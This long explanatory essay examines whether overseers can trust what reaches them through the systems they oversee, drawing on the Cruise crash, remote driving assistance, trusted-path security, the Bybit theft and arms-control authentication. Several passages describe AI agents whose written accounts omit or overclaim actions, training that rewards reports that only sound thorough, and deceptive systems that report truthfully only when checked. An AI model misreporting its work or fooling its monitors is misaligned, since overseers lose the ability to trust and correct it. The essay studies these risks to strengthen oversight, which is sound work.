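# Can overseers trust what they perceive through the system they oversee?

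## What it means to oversee a system through its own reports and displays

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, define human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. They say an overseer needs the power to change what happens, control over their own actions, fitting intentions, and "epistemic access", which means adequate knowledge of the situation. Of these, epistemic access is often the one in doubt, because many overseers perceive a machine only through pictures, forces, status lights or written messages that the machine itself produces or passes on. Since the machine they oversee also mediates what they perceive, they have to work out when those perceptions are evidence about it.

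### A crash seen through the car's own cameras

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, struck her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise's remote assistance staff were in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, and their view of the street came from the car. According to Fortune (2024), they received a three-second video, and by the time it arrived, the car's software had already labelled the event a side collision and begun to pull over.

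Luu, an engineer who published detailed notes on the later investigation, gives the timeline. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a 14-second clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise's communications staff drafted a press line saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, not knowing this was false. The full 45-second recording became available at 2:14 a.m., once the car was back at a Cruise facility. The first known internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m. from an engineer who had worked it out from the remote assistance data.

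Contractors had reached the scene at 10:17 p.m. and collected better evidence. One of them took more than a hundred photographs and videos and noted blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after the impact. This was an independent channel, a source of the same facts that the car could neither alter nor match. It was of little use that night because someone told the contractor to bring the phone in instead of posting the pictures to the usual chat channel, and the pictures reached the company's database only at 2:23 a.m., after the first press release had gone out.

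### From event to judgement

Information about the crash went from a sensor, through processing, to a display, and a person then judged what had happened. The picture can become false at any of these stages.

A sensor may miss what matters. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash, found that after the woman fell, most of her body, except her legs, was outside the view of the car's lidar object detection, which senses objects with laser pulses (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024). The software may then misinterpret what the sensor did detect. Cruise attributes the dragging to this step, because the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. According to Luu, the software allowed the car to move up to 100 feet, and it stopped sooner only because it wrongly registered a wheel-speed sensor failure when one wheel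 was spinning on the woman's leg.

Displays add choices about what to send, at what quality and for how long. Waymo, which also runs driverless cars, says in *Fleet response* (2024) that its remote agents can see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D graphic of what the car perceives around it, and can rewind. The feeds and the graphic come from different points in the chain, so if the software misclassifies an object, the graphic will carry the mistake but the feeds may not. An agent who compares them has some chance of catching a processing error, but neither will show something that every sensor on the car missed.

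The last element is the human overseer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The bus had its own cameras, but the tools Waymo describes for its agents use the car's feeds. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, so the mistake may lie in the agent's judgement or in an earlier step.

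People also tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even though they had the mammograms in front of them. Access to direct evidence therefore does not protect an overseer who defers to the system's summary.

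### Four settings

In force-feedback remote handling, an operator moves a control handle, a distant arm copies the motion, and motors in the handle reproduce the forces measured at the arm. The operator's view can also depend on the arm. Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) describes a robotic arm that carries cameras into a wrecked reactor to collect images and 3D data.

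A control-room dashboard condenses readings from many instruments into a few numbers, colours and alarms. Operators may rarely see the pumps and valves themselves, and the computer that runs the plant may also generate the display.

An augmented-reality headset draws labels, arrows or objects over the wearer's view of a real scene. The wearer still sees the scene, but the software controls what appears over it and can cover parts of it.

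An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, usually ends a job by writing an account of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such accounts with activity logs from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the accounts mentioned about one action in eleven.

Older research on trust in automation could assume that a designer decides what a dashboard shows and can test it. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent's account of its own behaviour. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, the account comes from the same process whose behaviour it describes. The activity log is more independent because the surrounding software, rather than the agent, records each action as it happens.

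### Why the picture may be false

Plain error is the most familiar cause. Nobody intended the Cruise software to misclassify the impact, and a second sensor with different blind spots might have revealed the mistake.

Training can lead a system to give its overseers a false picture even if nothing malfunctions and the system has no aim to mislead. Developers train many AI systems on human ratings of their output, and raters can reward only what they perceive. If a report that only sounds thorough scores as well as one that is thorough, and takes less work to produce, training will favour sounding thorough. More ratings of the same kind would strengthen this tendency.

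Outsiders may interfere with oversight by attacking the AI system, its communication link with the overseers, or the overseers themselves (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Human Oversight of AI*). In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone intercepts the traffic between two endpoints and changes it. Another attack leaves the system's output unchanged but falsifies the explanation that goes with it. Ditz and colleagues think this can be more dangerous than having no explanation, because it creates unjustified trust. Presenting false signals as genuine is called spoofing, whoever does it. Cryptographic signatures can expose changes made in transit, but they can't reveal that a sensor failed to register a pedestrian.

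The remaining cause is deliberate deception, where the system sends a signal because it will give the overseer a false belief. A deceptive system may be able to sign its own false report, and it may report accurately when it can tell that someone will check. A spare sensor that guards against error fails against deception if the system can predict what the sensor will show and arrange things to match.

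A false report alone rarely shows which cause produced it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) counts cases where an agent's final message reports work that its own log shows it did not do, and deliberately leaves intent out of the criterion. The cause is no easier to identify when the overseers are regulators and the mediator is a company. After the San Francisco crash, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, accused Cruise of hiding the dragging. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It concluded that staff had meant to disclose the dragging to regulators by playing the full video without comment, and that internet trouble had probably spoiled the picture in three of the meetings. But the firm was working for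 Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the department saw.

### True, unaltered, complete, current

A signal can have some of these four properties and lack others. It is true if it matches the facts, unaltered if it arrives as it left its source, complete if it omits nothing relevant, and current if it describes the present situation.

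The Cruise car's "side collision" label would have been false even if the label had been transmitted perfectly. The 14-second clip was accurate but badly incomplete. An agent's summary can likewise contain only true sentences and still omit the one action its user would have objected to.

How current a signal is matters most when someone has to act on it at once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven driverless-car companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays between car and remote agent of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports median delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established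 a limit for remote advice. It also asks whether delay explains the wrong answer in Austin. A quarter-second delay seems a weak explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms were still out when it drove on, but the delay on that connection is not public.

### What a reading of "normal" is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a doubtful display costs. Suppose a machine has a fault 2% of the time. An honest but imperfect display reads "normal" in 5% of faults and in 99% of sound states. The chance of a fault, once the display reads "normal", is the share of all "normal" readings that occur during faults:

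(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.001 / 0.9712 ≈ 0.1%

So the reading cuts the risk about twentyfold. If there is also a 10% chance that the display reads "normal" whatever happens, perhaps because it has frozen, then "normal" appears in 14.5% of faults (0.9 × 5% + 10%), and the same formula gives a risk of about 0.3%. If the display always reads "normal", the reading carries no information and the risk stays at 2%.

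| What the overseer consults | "Normal" during a fault | "Normal" in a sound state | Chance of a fault after "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display | 5% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Display with a 10% chance of being stuck | 14.5% | 99.1% | 0.3% |
| Display that always reads "normal" | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Separate gauge | 10% | 100% | 0.2% |

The last row is a separate gauge that misses one fault in ten and never gives a false alarm. When it reads "normal" beside the useless display, the risk falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The gauge misses twice as many faults as the honest display, but its "normal" reading lowers the risk more than the same reading from a display with a one-in-ten chance of being stuck.

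The 0.3% figure assumes that the display sticks independently of the fault. This is reasonable for a frozen screen but not for an attacker or a deceptive system. Suppose the display behaves exactly as specified when the system is sound, including occasional false alarms, but reads "normal" during every fault. The risk after a "normal" reading is then back at 2%, and the overseer could not detect the problem from any record of the display's behaviour in sound states, however long. The gauge's figure likewise holds only if whatever corrupts the display does not also corrupt the gauge.

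### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the organisation using it (the deployer) to carry out.

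Much of the overseer's view therefore comes from the company whose product is being overseen, and the article does not mention any source of information outside the system. The closest it comes is a requirement that, with some exceptions, two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This guards against one person's carelessness, but it adds little protection against incorrect information if both people read it from the same screen. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

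None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

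### Four views

People in four fields have had to decide how to handle a mediator that nobody fully trusts, and they favour different approaches. Computer security specialists favour a trusted path, a protected connection that other software can neither imitate nor intercept. Arms-control inspectors have often had to work on the other side's territory and through its equipment. They traditionally let the inspected party carry the data, provided that authentication proves which instrument produced them and that nobody changed them afterwards. Theorists of human-AI assistance start from the overseer's limits. A person may understand less from a raw feed than from a well-chosen selection, so a mediated picture can be better. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, focus on the mediator itself and try to train systems whose reports are true.

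Much of the disagreement is about what the mediator controls. Authentication may be enough if the mediator controls only the transmission, but an authentic reading can still mislead if the mediator can also arrange what the sensor detects. The views also differ on whether the overseer could use unprocessed evidence, and on what an independent channel would cost in a place like a reactor vessel. If a system is trained to report truthfully, it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that the training had worked without some other access to the facts, at least in a sample of cases that the system cannot identify in advance.

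## The case for a path the system cannot touch

Computer security engineers argue that overseers need access to the facts that doesn't depend on the system they oversee. A program that draws the screen can draw the same picture whether it is behaving well or badly. If it does, the picture is no more informative than a display that always reads "normal", and it gives the overseer no reason to change their estimate of the risk. A padlock icon or a message that a security check has succeeded doesn't help, because the program can draw those too. So the engineers want a screen, or part of one, that the suspect program cannot draw on.

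### Fake login screens and the secure attention key

The classic case is the fake login screen. On a shared computer, an attacker logs in normally, starts a program that fills the screen with a copy of the login page, and walks away. The next person types a name and password. The program saves both, displays the usual message about a wrong password and quits, and the real login page appears. The victim assumes they mistyped, tries again and gets in. The copy can be exact, so looking more closely would not have helped. Microsoft's *Interactive logon*, a guide to a Windows security setting, warns of the same attack and adds that the attacker gains the victim's privileges.

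A secure attention key protects users from fake login pages. It is a key or key combination that ordinary programs can neither intercept nor block, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows. The kernel, the core of the operating system, deals directly with the hardware, so it receives the keystroke first. It recognises the combination and does not pass it on to other programs. It then removes from the screen any program that might be posing as the login page before starting the real one. Even if a fake page displays "press Ctrl+Alt+Del", pressing those keys replaces it with the real page.

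Early trusted paths used a key that sends no character, so a program had nothing to imitate, according to *SC-11 Trusted Path*, an entry in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. Later ones used key combinations, which differ between platforms and, according to the entry, may not provide a trusted path in every case.

Linux's secure attention key kills every program that has open access to the console, meaning the machine's own screen and keyboard (Morton, 2001, *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*). This includes the graphical display, which then restarts. The key has also killed some harmless background programs that were holding the console open by mistake. Only the superuser, the account with full rights over the machine, can reassign the key, so it offers little protection if the suspect program has those rights, as an AI agent with administrator access to its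 overseer's computer would.

The key also depends on habit. Morton says users need to learn to press it before they log in, because a fake page that never mentions the key will still fool anyone who doesn't notice the omission. Windows administrators can turn off the requirement to press it, which makes logging on easier for people with certain physical impairments but, as Microsoft warns, exposes passwords to interception.

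### The 1985 requirement

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard for grading computers that would hold classified information, defines a trusted path as a direct connection between a person at a terminal and the trusted computing base. Untrusted software cannot imitate this path. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the system's security. "Trusted" here means that people rely on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy.

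B2 is the lowest grade that requires a trusted path, and it requires one only for initial login and authentication. Only a user may start it. B3 requires the path whenever a person needs to be certain of reaching the trusted computing base, such as when changing security level. It also requires the path to be logically isolated and "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". A1, the top grade, has the same trusted path requirements as B3.

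B3 is looser than B2 in one respect, because the trusted computing base may start the path as well as the user. At B2, where only users can start it, they can dismiss any "secure" screen they didn't request, but at B3 they can't rely on that rule. B3 probably allows this because the system sometimes has to start the communication. For example, a B3 system must notify users immediately when the security level of their session changes.

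Isolation stops other software from reading or altering what passes along the path. Without it, a malicious program could wait for a real login and record the password or change the text on the screen. "Logically" means that rules in the hardware or the operating system keep the path's traffic separate from other traffic, even though it uses the same keyboard and display as other software.

The path must also be unmistakable, because an attacker may not need to break into it if they can place a convincing copy beside it. This is a particular risk at B3, where an unexpected message may be real. *SC-11(1) Irrefutable Communications Path*, myctrl.tools' copy of a later NIST requirement, likewise requires that users can recognise the source without fail if the system can start the path. It suggests using an area of the display that other applications cannot reach, or an identifier that nobody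 can spoof. An augmented-reality headset lacks such a protected area if its applications can draw anywhere in view.

### Whether people notice

"Unmistakable" is partly a claim about people, and an experiment with bank customers gives reason to doubt it. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to do five online tasks on a laptop. The first needed no login and the second used a normal one. Software on the laptop then made the last three logins look more and more suspicious, while the real connection to the bank stayed encrypted.

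In the third task, the software removed the browser's padlock and "https", which normally indicate an encrypted connection. In the fourth, it also removed the picture each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's real page. A notice in its place, with "maintenance" misspelled, said the bank was upgrading the feature. In the fifth, a full-page browser warning replaced the password page and advised the customer to close the site.

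The researchers also varied the stakes. Nineteen people played a doctor using a test account. Another 20 played the same role but were given an extra paragraph about the doctor's concern for security, and 28 used their own accounts.

| What changed | Entered the password, all participants | Entered the password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture missing as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
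| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because Schechter and colleagues dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm. People using their own accounts behaved more securely overall than the role players did (p = 0.037), so the last column is probably the better guide to real life. It may still understate their caution. Three of them said they had typed their passwords at the warning page, but the software recorded no password, so the researchers left them out. Three other people didn't sign the consent form because they were worried about privacy. The sample was mostly students, and everyone saw the changes in the same order, so we can't tell from the figures which indicator works best.

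Even with those allowances, the result for the missing picture is bad. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without the picture, but 92% of the participants using their own passwords logged in without it. The picture could also do harm when it was present, because an attacker between the customer and the bank can fetch and display it. One participant ignored the browser warning because the right picture appeared.

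Security engineers' partial answer is the secure attention key, which protects people who press it out of habit even if they notice nothing wrong, whereas a padlock icon protects only those who check for it every time. But a fake page can leave out the step of pressing the key, and the experiment suggests that people are poor at spotting what is missing. A sturdier design makes the trusted path the only way to give approval, so that a fake screen can't collect anything useful. Signing devices are meant to work this way.

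### Keeping the trusted part small

A trusted path leads to the trusted computing base, so it is only as trustworthy as the code there. The Department of Defense traces its approach to a 1972 report for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson & Co. The report set three requirements for the mechanism that checks every access to data. It must be tamperproof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

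The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose each line of code has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker take over the trusted screen. A program of 10,000 lines would then have about a 37% chance of containing no such flaw (0.9999 to the power 10,000). For 100,000 lines the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and a modern desktop operating system has tens of millions of lines. Real flaws cluster, and testing removes many of them, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly confidence falls as the amount of code grows.

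B3 therefore requires designers to keep any code that is not essential to enforcing security out of the trusted part of the system, so nobody has to rely on that code. The Department of Defense says that at the high end of the scale, most of a system's components can be completely untrusted. This is attractive for an overseer, who could then trust what one small screen shows while treating the rest of a complicated machine as suspect.

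Parno, in *Trust Extension for Commodity Computers*, describes attempts to build such systems from scratch, though, as expensive, slow and unable to keep up with the market. Work on one such system, the VAX security kernel, took eight years, and the manufacturer cancelled it before release.

### Trusted displays on ordinary computers

Early attempts mostly built the trusted path into the operating system, which made the whole operating system part of the trusted computing base. Later researchers tried to put a small trusted layer beneath an ordinary operating system. In *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (2012), Zhou, Gligor and colleagues used a hypervisor for this layer, a program that controls which memory and devices the operating system can use.

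The operating system normally controls the keyboard and screen. When a protected program needs to communicate with the user, the hypervisor takes those devices away from the operating system and gives the program sole use of them. The program operates them with its own simple drivers. When it finishes, the hypervisor returns the devices to the operating system.

Much of the difficulty comes from how devices connect to the rest of a PC. They share a range of memory addresses and send the processor signals called interrupts. A hostile operating system could configure a second device to respond at the screen's addresses and capture data on its way to the screen, or it could forge the keyboard's interrupts. The hypervisor therefore has to check the configuration of the other devices as well as the screen and keyboard it is protecting.

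The user still has to know that the hypervisor is running, since a hostile operating system could perfectly imitate the protected screen. Zhou and colleagues use a simple handheld device for this check. A security chip in the computer records which software has started and signs the record, and the handheld device verifies the signed record. The device holds no secrets, so a thief would learn nothing from it. The user must still trust the device, the chip and the hypervisor, but these are far fewer components than the user had to trust before.

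Processor makers later added enclaves, protected areas of memory that the operating system cannot read. An enclave protects a program's calculations, but the program still depends on the operating system to display anything on the screen. Enclaves can also end up containing a lot of code that must be trusted. To run Windows programs in one, Baumann and colleagues put a whole Windows 8 library inside, which greatly enlarged the trusted computing base.

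### What you see is what you sign

Approvals need more than a protected screen. A digital signature, computed from a string of bits and a secret key, proves that someone with access to the key signed those exact bits, but it doesn't prove what that person saw. If a computer displays a contract for €100 but sends the signing device one for €10,000, the device will produce a valid signature on the €10,000 contract.

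Cryptographers call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign". The signing device must generate the display from the bits it is about to sign and show it on a screen that no other software can alter. The person must also be able to understand it. Designers can meet the display requirements with engineering alone, but whether the person can understand the display depends on how complicated the action is.

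European payment law applies the principle to a simple action, approving a payment, through a technique called dynamic linking. The rules are in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the EU's technical standards on customer authentication, which have applied since September 2019. Under Article 5, the bank or other payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. At every stage, the provider must also protect the information the payer sees.

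A provider can compute such a code as

code = MAC_k(amount, payee, n)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that only a holder of the secret key k can produce, and n is a number for one use only. Suppose that malware on a laptop changes the payee from Anna to Boris but leaves "Anna" on the laptop's screen. The bank receives an order to pay Boris and sends those details to the customer's phone, which displays "Boris". A customer who reads the phone will refuse. If the malware has somehow obtained a code for Anna, it cannot use it, because the bank calculates the code for Boris and the two don't match. This is effect binding: the approval covers one exact action and cannot authorise another.

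The attack still works if the customer approves without reading, or if the malware also controls the phone's display. Article 9 of the regulation lets one phone handle both the payment and the approval, as long as the provider uses separate secure environments on it and has mechanisms to guard against tampering.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit's staff had approved the transaction that made the theft possible, using separate hardware devices meant to make such approvals safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

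The money was in a cold wallet, a store that Bybit kept apart from its everyday systems. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, that acted only with signatures from at least three authorised people. The signers prepared transactions on a web page that another company, Safe{Wallet}, provided. Each then signed with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the secret key. They meant to make a routine transfer that day to Bybit's hot wallet, the online account for daily business.

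The attackers, whom the FBI identified as the North Korean Lazarus Group, had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the code behind the web page. For other customers the page went on working normally. When the code recognised Bybit's cold wallet, it did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer wanted.
2. It replaced the details with those of the attackers' transaction.
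3. It sent the altered version to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. It put the original details back beside the new signature and passed them on for the next signer.

From the last step, Rivas and colleagues infer that every signer's web page showed the transfer they expected. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that helped trace the money, says the same in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The signers' devices received a different transaction from the one shown on the page.

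| Part of the transaction | Routine transfer to the hot wallet | What the devices received |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's own hot wallet | A contract that the attackers had written |
| Amount of ether, Ethereum's currency | The sum to move | Zero |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |
| Attached data | Normally none | A long code in the form of a token transfer |

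A delegatecall makes a wallet run another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own. The attackers' contract had a function called "transfer" that had the same form as an ordinary token transfer but instead overwrote the stored address of the program that controlled Bybit's wallet. The wallet then ran the attackers' program, and they emptied it.

How much the signers could have read on their devices depended on the model. Some hardware wallets can display structured messages field by field, under an Ethereum standard called EIP-712. Others leave the owner to approve a message without seeing its contents, which the industry calls blind signing. Fierman says that Bybit used a Ledger device and that the signers did not verify the full details on it. Rivas and colleagues recreated the good and bad requests with other products, a Trezor device and the MetaMask browser wallet. Both showed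 the fields, but the requests differed mainly in long strings of letters and digits and in one number, the operation type.

A signer who noticed the 1, which marked a delegatecall, might have stopped the theft. But the clue was weak, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January to move another kind of token. EIP-712 can display the fields of a message, but not what an instruction packed inside one of them would do.

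So the separate device did much of what engineers ask of a trusted path. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the attackers took its keys or altered its screen, and the signatures were tied to one exact transaction, which the blockchain carried out as signed. But the signers lacked a description they could understand, and they had no way to learn what the strings should be except from the web page. Having three signers added little, since all three relied on the same page. A person who approves an AI agent's commands is in a similar position if the agent writes the description on the approval screen.

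Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends calculating the hash of the intended transaction on a separate, secure computer. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the transaction does, and the signers would compare it byte by byte with the one on their devices. This would have exposed the swap if the signers had compared every character. Bank customers' response to a missing picture suggests that people may not be that careful, so it would be optimistic to rely on this check alone to protect a billion dollars.

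Safe{Wallet} has since added a check that each signature matches the transaction it is attached to. The swapped transactions would have failed this check, because the attackers' code attached signatures for one transaction to the details of another. But Rivas and colleagues point out that attackers who control the page's code can also change what it displays. They could submit the malicious transaction with its matching signature and show a harmless one on the screen.

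Limiting what the wallet can do looks more promising. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only to transfer ether and tokens, and that a purpose-built contract could have presented both operations in readable form. Trail of Bits advises disabling delegatecalls, or adding a time lock that holds funds long enough for someone to react. The alternative, programming the device to interpret every possible contract, would fill it with complicated code that everyone would have to trust, so a small trusted computing base can give plain descriptions only if the list of permitted actions is also short.

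### What lies behind the last link

Bybit's signers had to judge data, and their devices held all of it, so a good enough display could have shown them everything they needed. Most overseers of machines have a harder task in this respect, because they have to judge something outside the computer. A trusted path from Cruise's car to the control room in Scottsdale would have delivered the words "side collision" unaltered, but that description would still have been wrong.

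The 1985 definition of a trusted path covers only the connection to the trusted computing base, not the accuracy of the facts stored there. The Department of Defense notes that the base can enforce security correctly only if administrators enter correct information, such as a user's clearance.

Engineers can extend the trusted part of the path closer to what the overseer needs to observe, for example by giving a camera its own processor and a private line to a screen that the overseen machine cannot reach. The trusted computing base then includes the camera, its software and its mounting, so the overseer has to ask who or what can move the camera or block its view. If the overseen machine carries the camera on its own arm, it can control what the camera sees without touching the line.

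The objection has less force for commands sent from the overseer to the machine. An order to stop originates with the overseer, so a protected line from the stop button to the power supply can carry it without relying on the machine's sensors or its account of events, although the overseer still needs some reason to press the button.

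## The case for authenticated data carried by the party under inspection

Inspectors often cannot have a private line to the sensor. A state that lets foreigners monitor its weapons programme will usually want to keep the equipment on its own soil and receive the data first, so that it knows what is leaving the country. Arms-control specialists call this state the host and the inspecting side the monitor. Many of them think the monitor can accept these terms if it can authenticate both the instrument and the data. Authenticating the instrument means gaining confidence that its hardware and software report accurately (Tolk, 2015, *Authentication in Arms Control*).

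The host can therefore read, delay or withhold the data, but it can't change them without the monitor noticing.

### A seismometer in a borehole

In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations for use inside the Soviet Union. The stations would detect underground explosions that violated a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), describes two demands that seemed to conflict. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviets could not send a false record. The Soviets had to be able to read everything a station sent, since it might otherwise transmit more than the treaty allowed. Encrypting the data would have protected the Americans against false records, but it would also have prevented the Soviets from reading what was sent.

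Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a message authentication code, the kind of checksum that banks use to approve payments. The Soviets could read the data at once, but they could check the code only when the Americans later gave them the key. Both sides relied on how hard it is to find a key that produces a given code from given data. The Soviets would have to work out the key from earlier messages to forge a record, and the Americans could hide a message in the code only by finding a key that turned the real data into the code they wanted.

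Public-key cryptography, which researchers first described publicly a few years later, removed the wait. The station would hold a private key that only the Americans knew, and would erase it if anyone tampered with the package. It would use this key to encode each reading along with the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The Soviets would have the matching public key, which decodes messages but cannot create them, so they could read each message before passing it on.

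One weakness remained because the Americans knew the private key and could forge messages too. If they produced a record of an illegal explosion, the Soviets could call it a fabrication, and no outsider could tell who was lying. Simmons points out that this would matter a great deal if the United States wanted to convince the United Nations, but not if its only response was to resume its own tests.

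### Simmons's chain of signatures

The solution was to have every party sign. With a host, a monitor and one outside arbiter, it works like this:

1. Each party builds its own signing unit, with a private key that only that party knows, and gives everyone the matching public key.
2. The units go into the station with the sensor. The first signs the reading, the second signs the first unit's output, and the third signs the second's.
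3. Anyone with the three public keys can undo the layers in reverse order and read the data.
4. If the station number, date and message number are as expected, the message is authentic.

If x is the reading and S is a party's signing operation, the station might send

message = S_arbiter(S_monitor(S_host(x)))

A forger would need all three private keys. A host could not disown an embarrassing message by publishing its own key, because the other two layers would still authenticate it. The parties can use different algorithms. If the host and the arbiter conspired, the monitor could still tell from its own layer whether a message was genuine, though it might be unable to convince anyone else.

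Simmons's article *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) presents this approach as a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. In this scheme, each party has to trust only the part it supplied, nothing is secret from the host, and the parties could forge data undetected only if they all colluded. But the article assumes that a suitable sensor already exists and that the only way to cheat is to manipulate its data.

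### Messages hidden in signatures

Both sides also have reason to worry about the equipment itself. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) distinguish certification, in which the host checks that the system will not leak secrets, from authentication, in which the monitor checks that the readings are true.

A signature can itself leak secrets. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes a Carter-era plan to shuffle 100 American missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviets would not know which to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one signed bit, missile or no missile, which would let Moscow count the missiles without locating them. But ten more bits would be enough to identify a silo, since 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. Some signature schemes use a fresh random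 number for each signature. A sensor designed to cheat could try different numbers, about a thousand of them, until ten agreed bits of the signature matched the silo's number. The signature would still be valid and look like any other.

Anderson's remedy is a scheme such as deterministic RSA, which leaves the signer no random choice. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a more active role for the host. The sender proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the receiver. The host alters the questions and answers on the way, which destroys any hidden message but leaves the proof intact. A sensor could still signal through small variations in timing, which need a separate defence.

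### Checking the instrument

The danger for the monitor is a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the instrument pass items it should reject. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) discusses this danger for a store at Mayak in Russia, built with American help to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. The exact make-up of the plutonium was a Russian secret, so the proposed detectors would sit behind an information barrier that hid the measurements and showed inspectors only a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. The host would probably also supply and operate the equipment.

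The simplest check is to measure radioactive sources whose properties the monitor has confirmed on its own equipment. This will expose a broken or badly designed detector, but a detector with a hidden switch can work correctly until someone triggers the switch. Kouzes and Fuller therefore want inspectors to read all the software, rebuild it from its source code with the same tools and confirm that the installed version is identical. They also want inspectors to have photographs of the circuit boards to compare with the design. They suggest choosing an older, simpler processor over a more powerful one, because every unnecessary feature adds to what inspectors must check.

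Inspectors can't take a detector apart once it has measured secret material, and each side wants to be the last to handle the detector before the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues address this with random selection. The two sides design the system together, and the host certifies several copies. The monitor then picks one at random for use and takes at least one other home to dismantle.

Suppose there are n copies, the host has doctored k of them, and the monitor dismantles m. If dismantling always reveals tampering, the host succeeds only when the copy in use is doctored and all the dismantled ones are clean:

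P(success) = (k/n) × C(n − k, m) / C(n − 1, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten copies and one dismantled, the host does best by doctoring five, which gives it a 28% chance of success and a 50% chance of exposure. If the monitor dismantles three, the host's best chance falls to 13%, and trying for it carries a 53% risk of exposure. A host that would lose a great deal by being caught should find these odds unattractive, but they are hardly proof that the instrument is honest.

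The calculation also holds only if nobody swaps a copy after the draw. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, in *Defining the Questions*, compare the problem to stage magic. People often miss changes they are not attending to, so a distraction such as a fire alarm or a birthday cake could cover a switch. A host could also steer the choice, for example by making one unit easier to reach when time is short. Hauck and colleagues advise sealing each unit as soon as an inspector selects it.

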